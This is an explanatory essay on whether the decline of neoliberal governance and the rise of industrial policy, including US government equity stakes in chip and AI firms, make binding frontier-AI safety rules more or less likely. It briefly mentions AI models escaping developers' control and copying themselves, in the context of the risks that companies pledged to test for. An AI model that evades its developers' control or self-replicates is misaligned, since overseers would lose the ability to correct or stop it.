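# How a shift away from neoliberal governance changes the prospects for AI safety regulation

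## What is neoliberal governance, and has it given way to something else?

Under neoliberal governance, the state leaves investment and technology to markets and mostly limits itself to setting and enforcing general rules. This approach took hold in most rich countries from the late 1970s, and the commercial internet and the modern AI industry both developed under it. Since the late 2010s, many of the same governments have gone back to subsidising factories, restricting technology exports and drawing up national plans for favoured industries. This is usually called industrial policy, meaning state action to steer which industries grow, through subsidies, tariffs, procurement, loans or ownership.

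AI is a major part of that change, because governments see advanced chips, and the models that run on them, as sources of both wealth and military power. Over the same years, some researchers, officials and company leaders have separately argued that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping its developers' control, and that the law should constrain the companies that make it. The record of the neoliberal decades gives reason to doubt that a state which no longer leaves technology to markets will be more willing to pass such laws.

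### What neoliberal governments did

Scholars have long disagreed about what "neoliberal" means, and the term is easier to define by practices than by doctrines. Neoliberal governments cut tariffs and signed trade agreements. They sold state-owned companies, lowered taxes on income and capital, and transferred supervision of whole industries to independent agencies. They also distrusted state investment, and "picking winners" became a derogatory term for it.

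Neoliberal governance contrasts with the "positive" state that came before it. In *From the Positive to the Regulatory State*, the political scientist Majone (1997) uses that term for the Western European governments of the postwar decades, which planned, owned major industries, produced goods and services themselves and stood ready as employers of last resort. This arrangement began to break down in the 1970s, when unemployment and inflation rose together and economists could not explain why with the models of the day. Critics accused nationalised firms of missing their social goals as well as their economic ones, and of serving politicians and trade unions. Majone remarks that these criticisms were not always fair, but they persuaded enough voters to matter politically.

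### Why freer markets brought more rules

Vogel argues in *Freer Markets, More Rules* that rich countries freed their markets in the 1980s and 1990s while writing more rules, so the supposed deregulation revolution of those decades never took place. In his account, each country did this in its own way, and governments drove the process more than business lobbies did.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a public utility. While a ministry owned the telephone network, ownership served as regulation, at least in theory, because the minister could order a lower price. Once the government sells the network, the private owner holds a monopoly and has a strong incentive to overcharge customers and shut out rivals. So the government needs a price rule, a competition law that covers the company, and an agency with the staff to enforce both. According to Majone, competitors in such industries exist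 because regulators constrain the former monopolist.

He adds two causes. The first was European integration. The European Community governed mainly by issuing rules, and by 1991 it was adding more of them to French law than the French authorities were. Member states then had to build agencies to carry them out. The second was that economic integration and the deficit limits in the Maastricht Treaty restricted governments' power to tax and spend, which left rule-making as the tool still available. Rules cost a treasury little because, as Levi-Faur (2010) points out in *Regulation & Regulatory Governance*, the main cost of regulation is compliance, and the regulated firms bear most of it.

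The result was the regulatory state, which governs the economy mainly through rules applied by agencies that are independent of both firms and politicians. *The global diffusion of regulatory agencies* (Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín) traced the creation of these agencies across 48 countries and 15 sectors between 1966 and 2007, and concluded that the autonomous agency had become the accepted model of governance.

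This history matters for AI because it shows that a larger role for the state need not mean more regulation. If governments turned to rules partly because they had given up ownership and run short of money, then a government that again owns shares and hands out subsidies has other ways to get what it wants and may feel less need for rules. Majone (1998) recalls that public ownership of key industries in Western Europe was supposed to make economic regulation unnecessary. Instead, governments found the nationalised enterprises so hard to control that they nearly forgot the purpose of regulating the economy in the public interest.

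In a rough comparison of rich democracies from 2005 to 2019, Kenworthy's *Regulatory policy* found very little correlation between how heavily governments regulated and how much they spent. The regulation scores come from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, and mix safety and licensing rules with tariffs and capital controls, so they are a poor guide to safety law in particular.

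### The evidence of a shift

The best-known statement that the old approach had ended was a speech on economics that Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave at the Brookings Institution in April 2023. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) blamed the hollowing-out of American industry on a set of ideas that favoured tax cuts, deregulation, privatisation and trade liberalisation for its own sake. He said these ideas rested on the assumption "that markets always allocate capital productively and efficiently". He argued that this had let whole supply chains move overseas while China kept subsidising both steel and the industries of the future, and that economic integration had not made China or Russia more cooperative.

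He proposed replacing it with a "modern American industrial strategy". The government would identify sectors that matter for growth and national security but where private firms will not invest enough alone, and put public money into them. It would also tightly limit sales of the most advanced chip technology to China to protect the American lead. His main example was semiconductors. The United States then made only about a tenth of the world's supply, and Congress had already responded with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside roughly $52 billion for chip factories, research and training.

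A speech is weak evidence of what governments do, and Sullivan's also had faults as history. *Trade Policy Still Matters to Renewing U.S. Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called its passages on trade inaccurate, especially the claim that American trade policy in the 1990s was mainly about cutting tariffs. Sullivan also promised less of a break than his admirers heard. He favored public money drawing in private investment, "not replacing it", and noted without complaint that the average American tariff was still 2.4 percent. He mentioned AI only in passing, once as a technology that depends on chips, and called for high standards in "trusted technology" without elaborating.

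Counts of what governments have done are better evidence. The main counts all draw on Global Trade Alert, an independent project that has logged state measures affecting foreign commerce since the 2008 financial crisis. The counts differ in how they decide which measures are industrial policy.

*Measuring Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and colleagues, 2025) defines industrial policy as intentional government action to alter the composition of the domestic economy for a public purpose. It classifies policies by their stated goals, so the same tool can count in one case and not in another. A Brazilian tariff on telecoms equipment counts because it aims to strengthen the national IT sector, while a Pakistani import duty that aims to raise revenue does not. The researchers trained a language model on 2,932 policy descriptions that research assistants had labeled by hand, then used it to classify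 about 47,000 descriptions. In the June 2025 version of the paper, the yearly number of industrial policies rose more than thirtyfold between 2010 and 2022. The rise was fifteenfold when they excluded awards to single companies, which some countries report in far more detail than others.

The count linked to the International Monetary Fund uses different criteria. *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) counts a measure if its description points to one of four motives (national security or geopolitics, secure supply chains, competitiveness in a strategic sector, climate) or if it involves a product on a list that includes dual-use goods, critical minerals and advanced technology. It reports 34,248 measures across 75 jurisdictions between 2009 and 2023. A statistical test for a change of trend put the break at November 2019, just before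 the pandemic. The latest update, *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues, May 2026), reports more than 52,000 measures since 2009. The total for 2025 was two and a half times the average before the pandemic.

The thirtyfold and two-and-a-half-fold estimates of growth in industrial policy cover different periods and use different criteria for which measures to count, but the studies also disagree about when the growth happened. Juhász and colleagues find a rise throughout the 2010s. *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026), which covers China, the European Union and the United States, finds a steady level of about 1,100 selective measures a year until 2019, then a jump to around 1,800 and a further rise to nearly 1,900 in 2022–24. The smaller multiple is safer to rely on, because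 a thirtyfold rise from a low base is very sensitive to how well the database recorded measures in its early years, although Juhász and colleagues tried to correct for this by using only measures logged in the year they were announced. All these figures count measures regardless of size, so a modest loan can count the same as a national chip programme.

The change in motive is probably more revealing than the totals. After 2008 governments mostly justified intervention on grounds of competitiveness and climate. Since 2020 they have talked increasingly about supply chains, security and rivals. Global Trade Alert's data for June 2025 show that Western governments cited geopolitics or national security for 54 percent of their measures, up from 22 percent in 2023–24.

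These counts are good evidence that governments now steer industry more than they did, but they don't measure regulation, so they can't show whether governments also restrain industry. Evenett and colleagues state that their data leave out product standards and market regulation. Juhász and colleagues set aside whether a policy binds anyone. One of their examples is Germany's AI strategy, which aimed at both competitiveness and "responsible AI development" and which they count as state aid.

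### The case that neoliberalism has not ended

The geographer Brett Christophers finds claims that neoliberalism is over "baffling". Christophers (2023) argues in *Calling time on the neoliberalism debate* that trust in markets was only one part of neoliberalism, and often the part that governments practised least. As late as 2020, for example, more than half of the European Union's member states still had some state control over retail electricity prices. The other parts were privatisation, deregulation, a shrinking welfare state and weak organised labour, and Biden's industrial policy left those in place. It used public money mainly to attract private money, and private owners would keep most of the infrastructure and nearly all of the firms.

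He borrows a test from the sociologist Vivek Chibber. Corporations happily accept industrial policy as long as their profits stay private, but they would fight hard against anything that gave planners real power over their investment decisions. The same distinction applies readily to AI. Companies welcome subsidies for data centres, but they would fight a legal power to stop them releasing a model. A government can offer many subsidies without coming any closer to having that power.

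Christophers, however, would consider neoliberalism over only when households have won back income from capital and the gap between chief executives' pay and workers' pay has shrunk substantially. By that standard, it has clearly survived. But if the test is whether governments still leave investment and technology to markets, the narrower standard used here, rich countries have moved well away from neoliberalism, and the security motive makes a quick return unlikely. Alami et al., in *Rebuilding the Ladder*, take an intermediate view, describing a partial retreat from neoliberalism, or mutations of it.

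It is also unclear what is replacing neoliberalism. *Will "Post-Neoliberalism" Mean Unfettered Markets or Unfettered Industrial Policy?*, a blog post from December 2024, says there is no consensus on what "neoliberalism" means, and that its opponents on the left and the right may have agreed on little beyond disliking it. This seems right, since at least three programmes are called post-neoliberalism, and they treat regulation quite differently.

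The progressive version, Sullivan's, pairs public investment with stronger rules on labour, the environment and corporate power. Phenomenal World's *Beyond Neoliberalism?* (2025), an essay in a journal of political economy, traces this agenda to the economist Joseph Stiglitz's 2015 report "Rewriting the Rules".

The nationalist version shares the complaint about markets but puts more weight on competition with rival countries. In a response to Sullivan collected by Brookings, Oren Cass of the conservative group American Compass praised the critique of market efficiency but argued that the United States should decouple from China, whereas Sullivan wanted only to reduce the risks of trading with it. In government, this version has coincided with cuts to regulators. Phenomenal World gives an example from outside AI. When contamination closed an infant-formula factory in Michigan, the Biden administration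 used emergency powers to fly in 27 million tins from Australia. In early 2025, whistleblowers at the same manufacturer said that it was again neglecting safety procedures, and by then the Food and Drug Administration had lost 3,500 staff to the Trump administration's cuts. The December 2024 blog post had predicted a similar pattern for technology, with deregulation in a few chosen areas and more public spending on technology companies' products and services.

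The developmental version is older than either. Governments trying to catch up with richer countries have long used state banks, import barriers and sector targets. South Korea, for example, banned car imports until 1988. Many of these governments had no neoliberal consensus at home to abandon, only conditions that lenders imposed. The World Bank's *Industrial Policy for Development* calls developing economies the most intensive users of industrial policy today, with business subsidies in upper-middle-income countries averaging 4.2 percent of GDP. Juhász and colleagues found that rich countries dominate, but they counted separate measures, while the World Bank measured the policy's weight in the economy, so both findings can be true. Poorer countries also have different aims, mostly wanting jobs and investment and giving security much lower priority.

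### What would count as a safety rule

Scholars use "regulation" so broadly that it can cover almost anything. Some of the definitions that Levi-Faur reviews include social norms and market pressure. For frontier AI, the narrower term "binding safety rules" is more useful. It means legal duties on frontier AI developers that aim to prevent severe harm and are backed by penalties or the power to stop a model.

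The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, obliges companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, as the Act defines it, to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can fine them or have a model withdrawn. Voluntary pledges are weaker. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with outside experts. A company that broke the promise would have faced embarrassment and perhaps a consumer-protection complaint. Informal pressure is weaker still. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris called the heads of four AI companies to the White House and told them they were responsible for the safety of their products, but no law obliged them to come or to change anything afterwards. That pressure may well have helped to produce the July pledge, but neither led to a statute.

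Three outcomes therefore need separate tracking: whether the state gains control over AI, whether it passes binding law, and whether the risk of catastrophe falls. State control means that officials can influence what developers build, whom they sell to and when they release it, whether through shares, contracts, export licences or informal pressure. A government can have a great deal of control without any safety law, and can use it to make developers go faster. Binding law may not address catastrophic risk; a duty to label AI-generated pictures, for example, is enforceable but does not stop a model from helping with a biological weapon. Risk can also fall without state control or binding law, if a company voluntarily tests a model, finds something alarming and holds it back. A fall in risk is the hardest outcome to observe, because nobody can count disasters that did not happen. The evidence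 has to come from changes in what developers do: whether they look for dangerous abilities before release, and whether anyone outside the company can block the release if they find them.

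## Did neoliberal governance hold AI safety rules back?

Most industries came under more rules during the neoliberal decades, but in the 1990s Congress and the Clinton administration decided that American internet companies should largely regulate themselves. The Biden administration began in a similar way with AI in 2023, by asking companies for voluntary commitments. This history is the baseline for judging any later change. It is less certain that this history explains why the United States still has no federal safety law for frontier AI.

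### From the internet to AI

Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996 "to promote competition and reduce regulation". One part of the Act, known as Section 230, made it national policy to keep the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Under it, courts may not treat a website as the publisher of what its users post, or hold it liable for removing, in good faith, material it finds objectionable. So companies mostly decided for themselves what to host and what to take down. Federal criminal law and copyright still applied to them, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking.

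Section 230 matters here mainly as a precedent, because it may give AI developers little direct protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), companies can still be liable for information they have developed themselves, and a chatbot's answer may well count as such information.

In July 1997 the White House extended the approach to online business in general, in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. The administration wanted "a non-regulatory, market-oriented approach" because business models were changing so fast that rules would probably be out of date by the time they became law. Companies would write most of the rules for online trade, while the state enforced contracts, protected copyright and prevented fraud. President Clinton directed all departments and agencies to follow these principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents,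 1997). The administration admitted that self-regulation might not be enough for electronic payments in the long run, but at first it preferred to monitor payment experiments case by case.

The commitments the Biden administration obtained in July 2023 followed much the same pattern. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to copy itself. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it) and to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. But each company decided how thoroughly to test and what to do about a bad result. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then available, so they excluded every product already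 on the market. Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Biden's officials, unlike Clinton's, treated self-regulation as temporary. They called the voluntary commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said new laws would be necessary. Congress has not passed such laws, and the White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

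In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 30 yes-or-no indicators to score how well companies had kept the eight commitments. They scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, using what each had published by the end of that year. The average was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but the company scores fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public safety information with the government.

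A zero could mean that a company did nothing or only that it published nothing, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. Some high scores are also misleading. The average for watermarking was 92 percent partly because companies that make no images, video or audio passed automatically. The scores are therefore poor evidence of how safe the companies were, but better evidence that the public couldn't find out, since the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues also caution that there was still little evidence on whether binding AI rules work better than voluntary ones.

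### How market habits could block rules

Critics of neoliberalism think binding rules did not follow because governments were used to letting companies regulate themselves. If officials presume that companies can do so, supporters of a rule have to prove it is needed, which is hard before any disaster has happened.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, points to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the Senate in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later the company was lobbying against the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned Governor Gavin Newsom about its effect on California's "innovation economy", and he vetoed it. The presumption against rules clearly influenced even Democrats, but it wasn't absolute. The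 state legislature had passed the bill, and Newsom signed a narrower safety law a year later.

Another complaint is that governments which outsourced work and cut staff no longer employ people who understand the technology well enough to regulate it. AI Now notes that the American and British AI safety institutes, set up in 2023 to test advanced models, developed many of their standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI. The institutes did rely on industry, but neoliberal cuts may not be the reason. Without a law that compels access, testers need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, however many experts they employ. Frontier AI is also so new that governments had little expertise in it to lose.

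### Rare disasters and cost-benefit tests

Since Ronald Reagan's presidency, most federal agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules before issuing them. An agency can use past accidents to estimate the benefits of a rule on an ordinary hazard such as car crashes, but its estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened depends almost entirely on a guess.

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion, and a rule costing $5 billion a year would prevent it entirely. The expected loss each year is the cost of the disaster multiplied by its yearly probability.

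| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected loss per year | Net benefit of the rule per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 1 in 2,000 | $5 billion | zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | −$4 billion |

The rule passes comfortably if the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 and fails badly if it is 1 in 10,000. Ten years without a disaster would be almost no evidence of which estimate is right, because they are 99 percent likely at the higher risk and 99.9 percent likely at the lower one. A real rule would also only reduce the risk, and if it halved the risk, it would just break even at 1 in 1,000.

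The estimate is even harder to make for frontier AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that regulators in finance or public health know at least some of the things that could go wrong, whereas nobody can draw up a full list for frontier AI.

Some people use cost-benefit reasoning to argue that governments should hold off on regulating AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks" because rules would delay AI's extraordinary benefits. But Cass Sunstein, probably the best-known defender of cost-benefit analysis, makes an exception when a risk, like this one, is potentially catastrophic and nobody can put a probability on it. He then favours a large margin of safety, achieved by the cheapest available means.

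Cost-benefit analysis can also justify far more action than governments have taken. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 a person, which is more than GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. His result depends on how well the spending works and on the same kind of guess about probability, but it shows that the method has no built-in bias against safety.

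The test probably had little to do with the lack of federal rules. Congress doesn't have to apply the test to its own laws, and it never gave an agency the power to write binding safety rules for frontier AI, so there were no such agency rules for the test to block.

### The economic case for rules

Standard economics, which neoliberal reformers usually appealed to, gives strong grounds for regulating AI. A cost that a company's activity imposes on other people is a negative externality. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that market prices leave out such costs, which gives the government a reason to step in with a rule or a corrective tax.

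In the example above, a developer worth $500 billion could lose at most $500 billion in the $10 trillion disaster, because it would then be bankrupt. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, the developer's expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $5 billion a year on the safeguard, although society as a whole would gain from it.

Relying on insurers to police the companies would be a lighter remedy. But according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), this approach depends on tort law, the law of compensation for harm, and works poorly for rare extreme losses and for harms that are hard to trace to one culprit. Many of the AI disasters people fear are of these kinds.

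Governments have also made dangerous products safer without owning the companies that make them. In the United States, a company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. In the early 1960s one of the agency's reviewers, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

Aviation is a closer test of neoliberalism, because Congress deregulated air fares and routes in 1978 but left the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in charge of certifying aircraft. Flying kept getting safer, though partly because of better engines, navigation and training. But the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators of planes and medicines also had a long record of accidents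 and trials to learn from, which AI regulators lack.

American governments in the neoliberal period thus kept strong safety regulators where they already existed, but were much less willing to create new ones for digital technology.

### Two papers that blame neoliberalism

Wu's *Techno-Federalism* (*Harvard National Security Journal*, 2025) argues that neoliberalism and American federalism left a gap in AI regulation, which technology companies have filled. Federal agencies regulate particular activities, such as lending, while AI causes problems that spread across markets. States step in, but they compete for investment, so companies can influence the laws they pass. The companies become a third regulator alongside the federal government and the states. Wu calls this arrangement "techno-federalism".

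Wu's best evidence is about lobbying. Workday, which sells personnel software, circulated a model AI bill in California, and the bill's wording appeared verbatim in bills there and in five other states. Wu also shows that neoliberal politicians were willing to use federal power against regulation through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush each signed 64 preemption statutes, and in May 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

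Wu chose these examples to illustrate the argument, and they don't test it. Workday's bill concerned workplace software rather than catastrophic risk, and Wu doesn't compare it with bills that companies failed to shape. Wu also counts nearly 750 AI bills in state legislatures by November 2024, which doesn't suggest a general aversion to rules. Wu lists Anthropic among the critics of SB 1047 but omits the company's later letter to Newsom, which said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Wu attributes the veto partly to fear that AI companies would leave California, but a governor who wanted to build up AI as a strategic industry would have had the same fear. The history is also loose, since Wu dates the federal retreat from computing to the late 1970s but cites a low point in defence funding that came in 1975. And because Wu blames the constitutional division of powers as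 well as neoliberalism, the evidence can't show how much each contributed.

In *AI Policy for Whom?*, a 2025 conference paper, Ericson, Carli and colleagues argue more broadly that neoliberal ideology dominates AI policy almost everywhere, including in the EU's AI Act. They say lawmakers assume citizens are rational individuals who can protect themselves by giving or refusing consent, and rely on fines to make companies behave. Since large companies can treat fines as a minor cost of business, Ericson and colleagues want regulators to suspend systems, order audits and bar offenders from government contracts.

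The point about fines is sensible, but the paper is a conceptual essay that doesn't compare laws systematically. Ericson and colleagues write that the AI Act has no framework for assessing systemic risks, by which they may mean harms to whole communities, but the Act does require developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks. They also find neoliberal ideas in the AI policies of China and South Korea. If every government is neoliberal, neoliberalism can't explain why only some have binding rules.

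Comparing the European Union with the United States is more informative than either paper. Both freed their markets in the same decades, but the EU passed a binding AI law while the United States relied on promises. This suggests the main obstacle was the American habit of exempting digital companies, rather than neoliberalism in general. Giving up on free markets would not necessarily end that habit. AI Now observed in 2025 that the Trump administration was presenting regulation as a way to lose the AI race to China, and that industrial policy had become the approved alternative to regulating AI.

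## Does owning part of the AI industry make a government a weaker regulator?

Since the summer of 2025, the American government has been acquiring shares in companies it considers strategic, and in 2026 it began discussing stakes in frontier AI developers. Critics on the left and the right warn that a government will be slow to restrain an industry it profits from. The history of nuclear power and other state-backed industries partly supports them. It also suggests that the size of the shareholding matters less than whether the officials who manage it or promote the industry also regulate that industry.

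### What Washington owns and what it might own

The government's best-known purchase is its stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it acquired 433 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, and became Intel's largest shareholder (Klaassen 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*). It paid $8.9 billion, or roughly $20.50 a share, without asking Congress for new money. About $5.7 billion came from CHIPS and Science Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and the rest came from Secure Enclave, a programme for making military chips. By July 2026 the stake was worth about five times what the government had paid, according to Wilkins and Tucker (2026) in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*.

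Many smaller deals followed. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, put the number of companies at 40 in October, in fields such as critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Klaassen repeated the figure in November. But the government doesn't yet own part of all 40, because the figure comes from the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026), which includes pending deals and warrants (rights to buy shares later). The dashboard also leaves out the Development Finance Corporation, a federal development bank that Congress authorised in 2018 to buy minority stakes. Hillman (2026), in *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, includes that bank and counted 37 deals worth $27.6 billion by the end of July. Intel accounts for about a third of that sum.

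Talks about the US government taking stakes in AI developers became public in June 2026. By then, White House officials had discussed the idea with OpenAI's Sam Altman for more than a year, according to press reports summarised in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that passed some of the profits on to the public. President Trump said that the public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies". In July the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted all the leading AI companies to give up 5 percent of their shares, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The idea had apparently not led to a deal by November, when *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu,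 2026) still treated it as one of several proposals.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would require companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics to issue new shares to a public fund until it owned half of each company. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion. The bill has been in committee since the day he introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to introduce it again.

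### How a shareholding could weaken a rule

A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn. If a rule delays a new model's release for outside testing, the developer starts earning money from the model later and may lose customers to a rival in the meantime. Investors then expect lower earnings, so the share price falls and the government's stake loses value.

If a mandatory delay cut OpenAI's value by 2 percent, or about $17 billion, a government with 5 percent of the shares would lose about $850 million. If the same rule cut the value of every company in Sanders's fund by 2 percent, the fund would lose $140 billion.

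A government that weighed all the costs and benefits would not reject a safeguard to avoid a smaller loss on its shares. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, a safeguard that removed a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 was worth $10 billion a year. But a listed company's share price is reported every day, while the safeguard's benefit is an estimate that the company will dispute.

The government already had a financial interest in these companies before it owned shares, because it takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. In the long run, the tax from a profitable AI company should therefore be worth more to the Treasury than a 5 percent stake in it. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, favours collecting tax in the form of shares, partly because the Treasury would then share other investors' interest in the company's value. This would make it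 harder for companies to report large profits to shareholders and none to the tax authorities. But that shared interest would also give the government a reason to avoid safety rules that lower the company's value.

Beyond the interest a government already has in tax revenue, owning shares mainly ties it to particular companies. If a rule slows one developer and a rival takes its customers, the Treasury loses little tax, but a government that owns shares only in the first developer loses money. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that such a government might favour its own companies when it awards contracts, and that those companies could use the government's directors on their boards to press for rules that keep competitors out. That would be regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Altman's plan would reduce the favouritism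 because every leading company would contribute to the fund, but a rule that slowed all of them would then lower the value of everything in it.

Some observers suspect that the companies understand this. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) adds that Altman may want government contracts or Trump's friendship. These are guesses about motives, and Altman's stated reason is that Americans should share in the gains from AI.

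The conflict would be worst if the same department both invested in AI companies and oversaw them. The Commerce Department took part in 24 of the 37 deals that Hillman counted, including Intel. It also runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. If Commerce also held shares in OpenAI, the same cabinet secretary would be responsible for both the investment and the tests.

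The government's arrangement with Nvidia and AMD already comes close to this. The government owns no shares in either company, but according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, it takes part of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for letting them sell certain chips there. It therefore earns less if it tightens restrictions on those sales. This doesn't prove that the money changed the administration's decision, since it may have wanted to allow the sales anyway.

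### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has tried putting one agency in charge of both promoting and regulating a dangerous technology. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run an entirely state-owned nuclear programme. In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to build and own reactors, and told the AEC both to encourage the industry and to protect the public from it. The AEC did research for the companies at its own expense and waived some of its charges for nuclear fuel, which the government owned until 1964.

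The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of utilities asked to build an experimental reactor, later called Fermi 1, on Lake Erie south of Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be confident it could run there without endangering the public. The commission kept their report from the public and issued a construction permit. Trade unions sued, but the Supreme Court sided with the AEC in 1961. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was injured.

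A memo from 1972 shows how concern for the industry could affect a safety decision. Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser at the AEC, suggested that it stop approving a type of reactor building that used water or ice to condense escaping steam, which allowed it to be smaller and cheaper than the alternatives. Joseph Hendrie, a senior official on the regulatory side, found the idea attractive in some ways but replied that such a reversal "could well be the end of nuclear power". The AEC went on approving the design. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 had buildings of this type, but the main cause was a tsunami that cut off the power, and a stronger building might not have prevented the accident.

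By the early 1970s, public hearings had revealed that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's own scientists doubted its standards for emergency cooling. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety the following January, and a separate agency took over research and promotion.

The split did not immediately produce a tough regulator. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that the new agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many of the agency's staff had come from the AEC and had probably kept the habits they learned there.

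The Atomic Energy Commission is strong evidence that an agency with a duty to promote an industry will find it hard to regulate that industry. It is weaker evidence that owning shares makes regulation harder, because the commission didn't own the utilities and had no profits to protect. Its officials wanted nuclear power to succeed, and an administration that wants American AI to succeed can have the same bias whether or not it owns shares.

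### Governments that regulate what they own

David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro tested the effect of ownership more directly in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016). They compared government-owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States with privately owned ones subject to the same environmental laws. Their data covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

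Public facilities broke the law more often than private ones. Publicly owned power plants and hospitals were about 9 percent more likely to be out of compliance with the Clean Air Act and 20 percent more likely to have seriously violated it. Public water utilities had 14 percent more violations of health standards and were 29 percent more likely to break monitoring rules. Regulators were also more lenient with public offenders. They were 20 percent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital for violating the Clean Air Act than a private one, but only 1 percent less likely to impose a penalty of any kind.

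Konisky and Teodoro give both financial and political reasons. A public utility may struggle to pay for improvements because voters resent higher bills. Any fine on it comes out of public funds, so no shareholders lose money. Its managers can also ask elected officials to intervene, and a regulator can hardly close a town's only water supply.

Most of these facilities belonged entirely to local governments, while the regulators were state and federal agencies. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when a national government owns 5 percent of a private company. Private shareholders would still bear 95 percent of a fine on that company, so fines would keep most of their deterrent effect. The findings apply better to Sanders's plan, since the public would pay half of any fine on a company in the fund.

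Japan Tobacco is a closer match. Japanese law requires the government to own at least a third of the company. The finance ministry holds the shares and also supervises the industry, including the warnings on cigarette packs, which use only words, while many other countries require pictures. When the health ministry proposed strict limits on smoking in restaurants, lawmakers from the governing party objected, and the law passed in 2018 exempted most existing small restaurants and bars. But in 2019 Thailand, which owns its main cigarette maker outright, became the first Asian country to require plain packaging. Thailand's health ministry led that effort, which may explain part of the difference, though the countries differ in many other ways, such as the political influence of tobacco farmers.

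The American government's ownership of General Motors is ambiguous evidence on whether owning a company weakens regulation of it. The government took about 61 percent of the company in the 2009 rescue and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, General Motors began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that the company eventually linked to 124 deaths. In 2010, while the government was the main owner, the federal car-safety agency had decided not to open a formal investigation. But it had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any shares.

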